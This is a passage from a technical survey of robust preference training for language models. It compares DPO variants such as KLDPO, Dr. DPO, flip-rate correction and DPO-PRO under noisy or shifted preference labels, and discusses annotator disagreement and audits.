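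| Writing functions (HumanEval) | 87.8 | 88.4 | 85.4 |
| Basic Python (MBPP) | 60.6 | 69.0 | 70.2 |
| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench) | 37.8 | 40.0 | 40.5 |

The largest gain in mathematics is on school arithmetic, which is closest to the training data, and most of that gain disappears when the problems are translated into Spanish. This is odd for a method meant to help with distribution shifts. On basic Python, ordinary supervised training reached 69.4%, so robust training mostly recovered what the token-reward method had lost. Each result comes from a single training run. Using spans does seem to matter, since χ² weighting of whole responses scored only 18.6% on the competition problems. The robust methods took about 16% longer to train.

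### One radius or several

With a ball around the whole joint distribution, the adversary may use up the radius on prompts that nobody will send. Suppose 5% of the training prompts ask for obscure legal drafting and have an average loss of 1.5, while the rest have an average loss of 0.4. If losses vary little within each kind, KLDPO at τ = 0.5 gives the legal prompts about 32% of the weight, even if real users never send them. A radius also doesn't specify a particular change. A KL radius of 0.223 is just enough for a minority to grow from 20% to 50% of the data, but it also lets the adversary discard the easiest fifth of all examples.

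Jian and Yang reply by splitting the ball into three sets with separate radii:

- The mix of groups can move by a limited amount from its training proportions.
- The prompts can change within each group. The algorithm looks for small changes to a prompt's numerical representation that raise the loss.
- The preferences can change for each pair, with a probability of up to ρ that the label is reversed.

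A developer who knows the prompts won't change can set that radius to zero. The set for preferences has a simple solution. Reversing a label on a pair with margin m raises the loss by exactly m, so the worst-case loss is

ℓ + ρ · max(m, 0).

The penalized loss is lowest at a margin of log((1 − ρ)/ρ), which is 2.9 for ρ = 0.05, and training reduces any margin above that. The penalty only limits confidence in pairs that the policy already ranks as the label does, whereas KLDPO gives extra weight to misranked pairs.

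They tested these sets on the emotion data, with six groups formed by clustering. The table shows Qwen2.5-0.5B's preference accuracy (%) when group proportions, prompt wording and preferences changed together.

| Method | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 82.6 | 76.4 |
| WDPO | 84.2 | 78.8 |
| Group set only | 82.1 | 76.1 |
| Preference set only | 83.2 | 76.1 |
| Prompt set only | 84.4 | 79.7 |
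| All three sets | 85.3 | 79.9 |

The prompt set accounts for most of the gain. It did better than the preference set even when only preferences had changed, averaging 85.0% against 83.3%. Small changes to the prompts may therefore protect against overfitting generally, which would weaken the argument for matching each radius to a particular shift. On LLaMA-3.2-1B, WDPO scored below plain DPO on nine of ten measures, whereas the three sets together had the best average accuracy in every setting. Changes on the Open LLM Leaderboard were smaller. Instruction-following rose from 75.4% to as much as 79.6% for the 8B model, and no score on the other five tests changed by more than 1.4 points at any model size.

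Defenders of a single ball can reply that separate sets are rectangular, like those for transition probabilities in an earlier section, so the adversary can use its full allowance for groups, prompts and preferences at once. That combination may be less realistic than any single shift, and a joint ball makes the adversary divide one allowance among the three. Defenders can also reply that extra weight on irrelevant prompts may do little harm. In the formula for KLDPO's margin, the best margin for one prompt doesn't depend on the weight of any other prompt, so a policy flexible enough to fit every prompt separately would lose nothing. Real models share parameters between prompts and train for a limited time, so there is some loss, but it should be smaller for larger models.

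A developer can use prompts from real users to estimate how far the prompt distribution has moved, without collecting new labels. Checking whether preferences have moved too requires new comparisons from those users.

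## What should training do when some preference labels are wrong?

Pessimistic robust training gives extra weight to high-loss comparisons, but some of these have a high loss only because the label is wrong. Suppose 5% of labels are wrong and have a loss of 2.13 each, while the correct ones have a loss of 0.13. KLDPO, the pessimistic method from the previous section, then gives the wrong labels 28% of the total weight at a temperature of τ = 1, and 74% at τ = 0.5. The problem grows as the policy improves, because a more confident policy has a higher loss on every wrong label.

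### High-loss examples that are errors

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, traced the poor results of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) to this weakness. They trained a small network on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend within two years, using ordinary training and two kinds of DRO, one based on CVaR and one on a χ² ball. Both DRO methods had lower test accuracy than ordinary training, even for the worst-off demographic group, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. Their training losses fell steadily, so the optimiser was working.

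The researchers then removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples in five rounds of 200, each time choosing those with the highest loss under ordinary training. Both DRO methods became accurate and stable. *Contextures* (2025), a later account of these experiments, acknowledges that the removed examples need not all be outliers. Zhai and colleagues also ran a test that avoids this objection by using known errors. They reversed a random 20% of the labels in the cleaned data. Ordinary training got only slightly worse, but both DRO methods got much worse and became unstable again.

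Their remedy, also called DORO, drops the fraction ε of each batch with the highest loss and applies DRO to the rest. With 1,000 examples, ε = 0.05 and α = 0.2, it ignores the 50 highest losses and averages the next 190. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) calls such a filter an "optimistic" layer added to a pessimistic objective. The table shows accuracy (%) for the worst-off group on COMPAS, face photographs (CelebA) and online comments (CivilComments).

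| Dataset | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR after dropping the highest losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 |

The gain is clearest on CelebA. On COMPAS the differences are below one point, and on CivilComments the confidence intervals for the two CVaR methods overlap.

The filter doesn't separate errors from correct examples of a rare group. CelebA's smallest group makes up about 0.8% of the data, so a filter with ε = 0.01 could in principle discard all of it. In one experiment, worst-group accuracy peaked at ε = 0.005 and fell at higher values. Zhai and colleagues conjecture that 0.005 is close to the true error rate, but discarding rare examples could also explain the fall. They chose their settings using group labels in the validation data, and none of the rules they tried for choosing settings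 without such labels was satisfactory.

### Tilting towards low losses

Instead of dropping high-loss examples, training can reduce their weight gradually. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, replace the average of N losses with

(1/t) · log( (1/N) Σ exp(t·ℓ_i) ).

This is the exponential tilt from earlier sections with a temperature of 1/|t|, pessimistic when t is positive and optimistic when t is negative.

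One test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with some labels corrupted. The table shows test accuracy (%). The last column is for training on only the uncorrupted examples, which is impossible in practice.

| Noise level | Ordinary training | Optimistic, t = −2 | Uncorrupted examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 77.5 | 79.5 | 82.8 |
| 40% | 71.9 | 76.8 | 82.0 |
| 80% | 28.4 | 45.5 | 79.2 |

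Optimism recovers about half of the lost accuracy at 40% noise and a third at 80%. Li and colleagues used t = −2 throughout, but the best tilt can depend strongly on the number of errors. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) reports a regression experiment in which the best t moved from −0.27 to −2.4 as the share of outliers rose from 0.05% to 44%. With the best t at each level, the error stayed near 0.12, while the error of ordinary training rose from 0.26 to 2.2. Choosing t from the data was nearly perfect with few outliers, but left an error of 0.49 at 44%.

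Li and colleagues also combine the two directions, with a negative tilt inside each group and a positive tilt across groups. Suppose one group has losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 3, where the 3 comes from a wrong label, and another has three losses of 0.8. The first group has the higher average loss (1.07 against 0.8). With a tilt of −2 inside each group, the groups' tilted losses are 0.30 and 0.80, so training correctly concentrates on the second group. This protects small groups without amplifying isolated errors, but the developer has to know which group each example belongs to.

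### Dr. DPO and two kinds of noise

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) applies an exponential tilt to DPO. It distinguishes pointwise noise, low-quality text such as a film review full of chatter, from pairwise noise, comparisons that mark the wrong response as preferred.

They study pointwise noise in the text that trains the reference policy, and argue that DPO already handles it through β. The usual objective amounts to maximising the expected reward over all policies within a KL radius η of the reference policy. The matching coefficient is

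β = √( Var[r] / (2η) ),

where Var[r] is the variance of the reward over the reference policy's responses. (The formula is exact for normally distributed rewards.) Quadrupling the radius halves β. A reference policy trained on poor text is a bad place to stay, so the trained policy needs a larger radius and a smaller β. In a test on film reviews, when all of the reference policy's training text was of low quality, β = 0.01 did better than β = 0.1. On Anthropic's HH dataset of about 170,000 dialogues, the best β fell as more rejected responses entered the reference policy's training data.

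Lowering β doesn't repair wrong labels. With 40% of the pairs reversed, a smaller β still gave worse results than training on the original pairs. For this problem Wu and colleagues propose Dr. DPO, which replaces the average DPO loss with

−β′ log E[ exp(−ℓ/β′) ],

where ℓ is the DPO loss on one comparison and β′ is a second temperature, normally 1. The weight of each comparison is proportional to exp(−ℓ/β′). The change takes one line of code.

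### Why Dr. DPO is optimistic

Wu and colleagues say that Dr. DPO optimises against the worst case, but their equations describe the best case. They write h for the log-likelihood of a label, which is −ℓ, and choose a distribution Q of comparisons near the training distribution P by

max over Q of E_Q[h], subject to KL(Q‖P) ≤ η′.

A higher log-likelihood means a lower loss, so Q is the nearby distribution that the policy already fits best, and training then improves that fit. A true worst case would minimise E_Q[h], which gives the pessimistic tilt, β′ log E[exp(ℓ/β′)].

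Wu and colleagues give an example with two comparisons, a correct one with a loss of 0.1 and a reversed one with a loss of 1.0. At β′ = 1, Dr. DPO gives them weights of 0.71 and 0.29, whereas pessimistic weighting gives 0.29 and 0.71. Wu and colleagues use β′ = 0.1, which puts almost all the weight on the correct comparison. They point out that this raises the total log-likelihood from −1.1 to −0.2, whereas an adversary would lower it.

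The same reversal affects the Dr. DPO theorem. It is stated as an upper bound on the loss under an ideal distribution with correct labels, but the proof bounds the log-likelihood from above, which bounds the loss from below. A small Dr. DPO loss therefore does not guarantee a small loss on correct labels.

Optimism is the right response to wrong labels, so the method can work even though its description is mistaken. But the description can still mislead anyone who chooses a method by its name. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) presents KLDPO as an extension of Dr. DPO, although the two tilt in opposite directions.

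A comparison's total influence on an update is its tilted weight multiplied by the weight DPO already gives it. The next table shows this influence relative to that of a comparison on which the policy is undecided. A negative margin means the policy disagrees with the label.

| Margin | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KLDPO, τ = 1 | 55 | 7.4 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| DPO | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
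| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.07 |

Dr. DPO makes its largest updates on comparisons with margins near zero, and only small ones when the policy strongly favors the response labeled worse. Every margin is zero when training begins, so Dr. DPO initially gives all labels equal weight. It starts to down-weight a label only after training on other labels has led the policy to favor the opposite response.

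This is a drawback when people truly disagree. If a share p of labels favours response A, DPO settles on a margin of log(p/(1 − p)), and Dr. DPO settles on β′/(β′ − 1) times that margin if β′ is above 1. At the default of β′ = 1, Dr. DPO never settles, and the margin in favour of the majority keeps growing. At this default, a 20% minority with different tastes has no effect on the final policy, and neither does a 20% rate of careless clicks.

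### Results with reversed labels

The main experiment trained Pythia-2.8B on the HH dialogues after reversing some labels at random. Accuracy is the percentage of test comparisons in which the policy's ranking matches the label. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the policy's response to the one marked as preferred in the dataset.

| Method | Accuracy, 0% reversed | Accuracy, 40% reversed | Win rate, 0% reversed | Win rate, 40% reversed |
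|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6 | 55.2 | 54.4 | 49.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 58.8 | 56.7 | 61.7 |

Dr. DPO's win rate is five points higher with 40% of the labels reversed than with none reversed, while its accuracy is seven points lower. Reversing labels is unlikely to have improved the policy, so the win rate probably partly reflects something else, such as chance or a quality of the text that makes GPT-4 more likely to choose it. The accuracy gain of 3.6 points at 40% is therefore more believable than the win-rate gain of 12.7 points.

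Dr. DPO also did better on the original labels, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors already in the dataset. Its tendency to fit the majority preference could also explain this. Accuracy depends only on which response ranks higher, so ignoring a minority preference does not lower it.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

Dr. DPO judges each label by the current policy. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, instead assume that every label has the same known chance ε, below one half, of being reversed. Their loss for a comparison is

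[ (1 − ε) · (loss with the recorded label) − ε · (loss with the label reversed) ] / (1 − 2ε).

Suppose 20% of labels are wrong (ε = 0.2) and the policy ranks a pair correctly with a margin of 2. DPO's loss would be 0.13 with the correct label. The corrected loss is −0.54 if the recorded label is correct and 2.79 if it is wrong. Averaged with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, it is 0.13, the same as DPO's loss with the correct label.

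Reversing a label adds the margin m to the loss ℓ, so the corrected loss simplifies to ℓ − εm/(1 − 2ε), which rewards confidence in the given label. Label smoothing, an older remedy, also uses ε but adds the reversed-label loss instead of subtracting it. This gives ℓ + εm, which penalises that confidence.

Rewarding confidence makes sense because random label errors make people look more divided than they are. If 90% of people prefer response A and 20% of labels are reversed, only 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the labels favour A. DPO then converges to a margin of 1.05, which matches the 74%. Smoothing lowers the margin to 0.59, further from the correct value, while correction restores it to 2.20, which matches the original 90%.

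The correction adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the DPO weight of every comparison, including the reversed ones, without trying to identify which labels are wrong. It relies on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones. At ε = 0.4 the added weight is 2, while DPO's own weight never exceeds 1. If the policy is flexible enough to memorise individual comparisons, this constant added weight can raise its margins without limit, even on wrong labels.

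Label errors also increase the amount of data needed. With a log-linear policy and good coverage, the bound on the shortfall in reward grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), so the same guarantee requires 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons. That is about 1.6 times at ε = 0.1 and 25 times at ε = 0.4.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the correction on 10,000 pairs of film reviews, with 40% of the labels reversed and a sentiment classifier as the true reward. After 1,000 steps on the noisy labels, GPT-2-large scored 0.99 with the correction, 0.88 with DPO and 0.83 with smoothing. DPO trained on clean labels also scored 0.99. The conditions suited the correction, since the flip rate was known and the researchers had discarded pairs with similar rewards. On the HH dialogues, where the flip rate is unknown, ε = 0.1 gave the best accuracy. With that setting, the correction improved Llama-2-7B's win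 rate over the starting policy by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for smoothing. When Wu and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels in their tests, the correction beat DPO by 1.9 points of accuracy, about half of Dr. DPO's gain.

### An adversary limited to the label

DPO-PRO, the method of Kim and colleagues, remains pessimistic but limits what the adversary can change. They argue that developers control the prompts and responses, while human preferences stay uncertain however much data a developer collects. So the adversary can only change the probability q that one response beats the other, and can only move it to a value p with

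(p − q)² ≤ ρ·q(1 − q).

The adversary moves q against the policy's current ranking. If the policy favours the first response, the worst case is

p = max{ 0, q − √(ρ·q(1 − q)) },

and if it favours the second, the worst case is min{1, q + √(ρ·q(1 − q))}. Training uses p in place of q. This equals the DPO loss plus a penalty, which is the size of the adversary's move multiplied by the size of the policy's margin. At ρ = 0.1, the move is 0.16 when people are evenly split and 0.04 when 98% agree, so the penalty falls mainly on confidence about contested pairs.

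For q = 0.74 and ρ = 0.1, the worst case is 0.60, and the best margin falls from 1.05 to 0.41. If q is between 0.35 and 0.65, the best margin is zero, so these comparisons don't move the policy away from its reference.

The method needs a value of q for every comparison. Developers can get one by averaging several labellers' votes, querying an AI judge repeatedly, or using a reward model's scores. With a single yes-or-no label, q is 0 or 1 and the adversary can't change it, so the loss is the same as DPO's. Smoothing the label beforehand restores some robustness, but the limit on how far the adversary can move q is then the same for every pair.

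To test the method, Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback, treating a reward model's preference probabilities as the truth. They simulated a flip rate by mixing each probability with the probability of the opposite preference. They also tested a public health task, which belongs to the next section. The table shows win rates (%) against the dataset's preferred responses, as judged by the reward model and then by GPT-4o-mini.

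| Method | No flips | Flip rate 0.3 | Flip rate 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 / 43.8 | 28.2 / 36.2 | 21.8 / 27.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 / 44.9 | 29.1 / 38.8 | 21.4 / 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6 / 43.2 | 27.8 / 35.2 | 22.0 / 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2 / 40.3 | 27.0 / 33.5 | 24.1 / 28.0 |

Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO does best at every noise level when judged by the reward model. But in their results at a flip rate of 0.3, Dr. DPO ranks first by both judges, and plain DPO ranks second.

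DPO-PRO leads clearly only at a noise level of 0.6, where most of the preference signal is reversed. A true preference of 90% becomes 42%, so a policy that fits the training preferences well learns to give worse answers. All the mixed probabilities lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and at ρ = 0.1 the best margin for each is zero. In theory, DPO-PRO then learns nothing, which is the right response to mostly wrong data. At a noise level of 0.3, most of the signal is still correct, and the optimistic method benefits from following it.

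### Rankings of several responses

Many datasets rank several responses to a prompt. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to such lists by treating a ranking as a series of choices: the best response from the whole list, then the best of the rest, and so on. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, let an adversary replace the recorded ranking with probability ρ. The robust loss is

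(1 − ρ) · (loss on the recorded ranking) + ρ · (loss on the worst ranking).

A list of K responses has K! possible rankings, but the one with the highest loss is always the reverse of the policy's ranking, so finding it only requires sorting the scores. If the policy scores three responses at 2, 1 and 0, a label in that order has a loss of 0.72 and one in the opposite order has a loss of 3.72. At ρ = 0.05, the robust loss for the first label is 0.87. With two responses, the formula becomes ℓ + ρ·max(m, 0), where the second term is the same penalty on confidence that Jian and Yang derived for shifts in preferences.

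The main test added two kinds of error to UltraFeedback's lists of four responses. A near-tie error swaps the two neighbouring responses with the closest scores. A top-rank error moves a worse response to first place. The next table gives Kendall's τ for Qwen3-8B on clean rankings. A τ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no correlation and −1 means a reversed order.

| Training rankings | DPO on pairs | KLDPO | Ordinary ranking loss | Robust, ρ = 0.05 | Robust, ρ = 0.10 |
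|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.331 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| All with near-tie errors | 0.281 | 0.310 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| 40% with top-rank errors | 0.302 | 0.296 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| All with top-rank errors | 0.039 | −0.016 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

For this model, training on whole rankings helped more than making the ranking loss robust. Robustness at ρ = 0.05 made a sizeable difference only when every training ranking had a wrong first choice, and at ρ = 0.10 the robust loss did worse than the ordinary ranking loss in every row. KLDPO did better than DPO with clean rankings and near-tie errors but worse with top-rank errors, as expected from the outlier problem.

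Results were better when a reward model ranked the policy's own new responses during training. With lists of four responses, a radius of ρ = 0.05 raised the 8-billion-parameter model's win rate against the dataset's preferred responses from 23.8% to 28.9%, as judged by GPT-4. The win rates were 24.2% at ρ = 0.02 and 25.8% at ρ = 0.10. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the best radius was 0.02. Wu, Qian and colleagues acknowledge that developers have to tune the radius.

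### What each method must know in advance

The methods give different results on the same labels. Suppose again that 74% of labels favour response A. The table shows what the developer has to supply for each method and the margin to which a flexible policy converges.

| Method | Needed in advance (value used here) | Margin for A |
|---|---|---|
| DPO-PRO | preference probabilities and a radius (0.1) | 0.41 |
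| Label smoothing | flip rate (0.2) | 0.59 |
| Robust ranking loss | radius (0.05) | 0.86 |
| DPO | nothing | 1.05 |
| Dr. DPO | temperature (2) | 2.09 |
| Flip-rate correction | flip rate (0.2) | 2.20 |
| Dr. DPO | temperature (1) | no limit |

The votes on one pair can't determine both how many people prefer A and how many labels are wrong. A 74% share for A could mean that 90% of people prefer A and 20% of labels are wrong, that 80% prefer A and 10% are wrong, or that 74% prefer A and every label is correct. Other comparisons can narrow the range. If 98% of careful labellers' votes on some pairs go to the same response, and labels are flipped at the same rate for every pair, that rate can't exceed 2%.

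Agreement between labellers gives a rough upper limit on how often they make independent mistakes. The InstructGPT labellers agreed 72.6% of the time, which would imply that about 16% of labels were wrong if every comparison had one right answer and labellers made mistakes independently. Some of the disagreement must come from taste or near-ties, so the rate of independent mistakes is probably lower. The calculation misses mistakes that labellers share, because those don't reduce agreement.

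Chowdhury and colleagues propose tuning ε by cross-validation, which is possible even when the validation labels contain errors, provided the errors are random. With a flip rate of ε, a policy with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of ε + (1 − 2ε)a, so the better policy still scores higher on average. At a flip rate of 0.2, true accuracies of 70% and 75% become 62% and 65%. But accuracy doesn't measure confidence, so the developer can't use it to decide whether the margin above should be 1.05 or 2.20. That decision requires repeated labels or a small clean set.

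Wu, Xie and colleagues found that the best temperature β′ for Dr. DPO also depends on the flip rate, falling as the rate rises. But the default of 1 seems to work over a wide range of random flip rates, which makes Dr. DPO the easiest of these methods to use without an estimate of the rate.

### Errors that follow a pattern

The kind of labeling error can matter more than the error rate. People can share a bias, such as a liking for confident or well-formatted answers, and they are more likely to make mistakes on close pairs than on clear ones. Reversals on close pairs are already frequent under the Bradley–Terry model, so mistakes there do limited harm to DPO. In the ranking experiment, near-tie errors in every training list lowered the ordinary loss's score from 0.362 to 0.322, while top-rank errors in every list lowered it to 0.103.

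Label errors are harder to handle when they share a bias. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested this by reversing HH labels based on the lengths of the two responses, so that shorter responses tended to win. When at least 20% of the labels were reversed, Dr. DPO was less accurate than plain DPO. The accuracy of the paper's own method, which reduces the influence of pairs with fragile margins, declined smoothly as more labels were reversed.

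Dr. DPO gives less weight to pairs with a high loss. This should reduce the effect of random label errors, because a policy can't predict them from the text and their loss stays high. If the labels are biased toward short answers, however, the policy can easily learn that bias. The biased labels then have a low loss and the correct labels that contradict them have a high one, so the weighting would suppress the correct labels. A fixed flip-rate correction also fails here, because it assumes that errors are equally likely on every pair. Noisy validation labels can't be used to detect the problem, since a policy that has learned the bias scores well on them.

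Newer methods try to estimate how reliable each comparison is. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates whether a label is correct, reversed or really a tie, then reinforces, reverses or neutralises it. It bases this estimate on the policy's own margin between the two responses, so a bias the policy has already learned could mislead it. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) learns a weight for each comparison by checking how training on it affects a second objective. This is useful only if the second objective is free of the bias.

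Evidence from human judges is limited. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), three people compared responses to 100 prompts after training on preference labels flipped at a 40% rate. DPO beat the starting model 62.6% of the time, and the paper's two corrected versions beat it 67.6% and 69.0% of the time, with uncertainties of two to three points. People can apparently notice the benefit of handling wrong labels, but the label errors here were artificial too.

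To test whether optimistic or pessimistic weighting suits a real dataset, a developer can have several new labellers judge each comparison in a random sample of those with the highest loss. If they mostly reverse the recorded labels, optimistic weighting is justified. If they mostly confirm them, the policy has missed real preferences, and pessimistic weighting would help it learn them. If they disagree with each other, the share of votes for each response can serve as its preference probability. The new labellers should not work under the same instructions and time pressure as the original ones, or they may repeat the same mistakes.

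## How does robust reward design differ from robust training on noisy preferences?

The cautious reward that Hahami and colleagues derive and the Dr. DPO loss of Wu and colleagues both use the function −λ log E[exp(−X/λ)], which gives more weight to low values of X. X is a score in the cautious reward, so the extra weight goes to unfavorable evaluations of a response, whereas X is a loss in Dr. DPO, so the extra weight goes to preference pairs that the policy already ranks as labeled.

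In the earlier example of ten reward models, two of which score a response 2 points lower than the others, the formula at λ = 1 raises their combined weight from 20% to 65%. Now suppose ten people compare answers A and B, eight choose A, and the policy favours A by a margin of 2. The loss on each of the two dissenting labels is 2 higher than on the others, and the same formula cuts their combined weight from 20% to 3%.

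Both results can be right, because reward model errors and random label errors do harm in different ways. Optimizing a policy for high scores leads it to responses that the reward model overrates, and a dissenting low score may be the only sign that a response is overrated. Optimization doesn't select for random label errors in this way. These errors pull each recorded preference towards an even split, and giving dissenting labels extra weight would pull it further.

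| | Caution about a learned reward | Robustness to wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| What is uncertain | The true quality of the policy's responses | Whether labels record what people prefer |
| When the risk function acts | During policy optimisation | While fitting the reward model or DPO policy |
| What can change | An adversary lowers scores or favours the reward models that give low ones | A helper favours comparisons with low losses |
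| Suitable direction | Pessimistic | Optimistic, if errors are random |
| What should set the radius | Reward error on the policy's own responses | The share of wrong labels |
| Effect of too much | The policy barely improves or hedges between mediocre responses | Minority preferences and rare cases disappear |

Pessimistic weighting of comparisons, as in KLDPO, is a third approach. Like robust training on noisy preferences, it acts on the data, but it assumes that high-loss labels are correct and will become more common among future users.

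*RewardUQ* gives a statistical basis for the distinction. Under the Bradley–Terry model, only the labels are random, while the reward is fixed and is uncertain only because the developer doesn't know it.

### One set of votes, several targets

A developer may not be able to tell from the labels alone which column applies. Suppose 80% of labels favour answer A. If everyone prefers A and 20% of the labels were flipped, the corrected target is (0.8 − 0.2)/(1 − 2 × 0.2) = 1.0. If every label is right and 20% of users prefer B, the target is 0.8. With DPO-PRO at a radius of 0.25, the adversary can move the probability by √(0.25 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.2, which lowers the target to 0.6.

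These targets correspond to margins of infinity, 1.39 and 0.41. At β = 0.1, a policy that starts with equal probabilities for A and B would give A 58 times as often as B even with the smallest margin, so users who want B would almost always get the wrong answer.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no analysis of anonymous votes can settle the matter. They count a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as −1, and describe each comparison by three quantities:

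- the average preference μ, which is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 here;
- the persistent disagreement d, which is the variance between people's own average answers;
- the share s of answers that would be "no preference" if the form allowed it, and that a forced choice turns into coin tosses.

The votes determine only μ, so s and d can take any values with s ≤ 1 − |μ| and d ≤ 1 − s − μ². For the 80% vote, s can be anything from 0 to 0.4, and d can be as high as 0.64. In one extreme case, 60% of people prefer A and the other 40% don't care. If half of those who don't care pick B, B gets 20% of the votes even though nobody prefers it.

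Two additions to the data can separate these cases. The developer can ask the same person twice, and can offer a "no preference" option.

| Explanation of the 80% vote | Same person changes answer | Two people disagree | "No preference", if offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A, but 20% of labels are flipped | 32% | 32% | 0% |
| A fifth of people prefer B | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| 60% prefer A and 40% have no preference | 20% | 32% | 40% |

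The gap between the two disagreement rates is always d/2. Even a small sample can be informative, because if flipped labels caused the split, the chance that ten people would all repeat their first answer is only 0.68¹⁰ ≈ 2%. This assumes that a person's answers are independent given their preference, but someone who remembers a mistaken first answer may repeat it, which makes the mistake look like a lasting preference. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data that satisfied their assumptions.

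Knowing who gave each label helps distinguish random errors from consistent choices, even if no labeller judges the same pair twice. Suppose a labeller judges ten pairs of short and long answers, and the long answer gets 20% of all votes on each pair. If those votes are random errors, the chance that this labeller picks the long answer all ten times is about one in ten million. A group that always picks it must have a lasting reason, though it may be a misreading of the instructions rather than a preference for long answers.

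### What repeated labels and audits found

People sometimes change their judgements of model responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of them. The rate was 59% where the original preference was slight and 74% where it was strong. Independent errors on 20% of labels would also produce a 32% rate of change. But some participants may have moved to "about the same" instead of reversing their choice, and ten people are too few for a general estimate.

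In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for unstable ratings in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of model responses. They found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same response to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. One person rated a routine greeting 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attribute 25 cases to having no real opinion, 14 to opinions formed on the spot, four to mistakes such as careless reading, and one to a genuine but unsettled preference. They inferred these causes from the content and the scores, without explanations from the raters. Because they selected the cases for inconsistency, the counts don't measure how common each cause is among all labels.

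They also used PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful prompts are on a scale from 0 to 100. When one person rated two wordings of the same prompt, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A correction with a single flip rate can't represent this directional difference, because it assumes that errors in both directions are equally likely.

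Filtering has its own bias, however, because an annotator who rates almost everything as extremely harmful will look very consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. They also warn that consistency checks can't detect when annotators interpret the criteria differently, such as when one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

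Auditors can ask people for their reasons. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this in *VariErr NLI* for a different task, deciding whether one statement follows from another. Four annotators labelled 500 items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, and explained each label. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

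By this test, 129 of the 878 distinct labels were errors. Removing them lowered the average number of labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50, so the items still had much of their original disagreement. The two rounds took about 20 minutes of work per item, which is practical for a sample of disputed comparisons but not for a whole preference dataset. If the labels were preferences, a change in an annotator's taste between rounds could also look like an error.

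*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses a simpler rule, which discards logically inconsistent labels as errors and treats judgements that vary without changing the ranking as genuine disagreement. This does not resolve the harder case of people who rank the same two answers in opposite orders. Treating the smaller group as mistaken risks under-representing some demographic groups, as majority voting did in earlier research that *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites.

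### Why DPO blurs the line

With a separate reward model, a developer can correct the labels while fitting the reward and then be cautious while training the policy. DPO does both with one margin. Lowering the target from 0.8 to 0.6 reduces that margin from 1.39 to 0.41. A developer could do this because they believe fewer people prefer A than the votes suggest, or just as well because they fully trust the votes but want to act on them cautiously.

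For a single pair, the developer could get the same 58-to-1 policy by keeping the target at 0.8 and raising β from 0.1 to 0.34. Over a whole dataset the two changes differ, because a higher β shrinks every preference by the same factor, while DPO-PRO mainly shrinks those with divided votes.

Neither temperature in Dr. DPO, β or β′, represents uncertainty about the quality of a new response. DPO trains only on the responses in its dataset, so even perfectly corrected labels don't show how good a very different response would be. A cautious reward can account for such a response if the uncertainty estimate is high for it.

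### Reward functions for a health programme

*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tests DPO-PRO on a task where the two uses are easy to confuse, because the language model's responses are themselves reward functions. The task comes from ARMMAN, a nonprofit that sends automated health messages by phone to mothers in India. Health workers can also make a limited number of live calls to keep mothers engaged with the programme.

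The simulation has 2,100 mothers and 210 live calls per week. A health worker writes an instruction, for example to focus on young mothers with low incomes. The language model turns it into a one-line formula that awards points for engagement and for features such as age. A planner then computes each mother's Whittle index, which estimates the long-term value of calling her now. The 210 mothers with the highest indices receive calls. The probabilities that a mother becomes engaged or stops listening come from past records.

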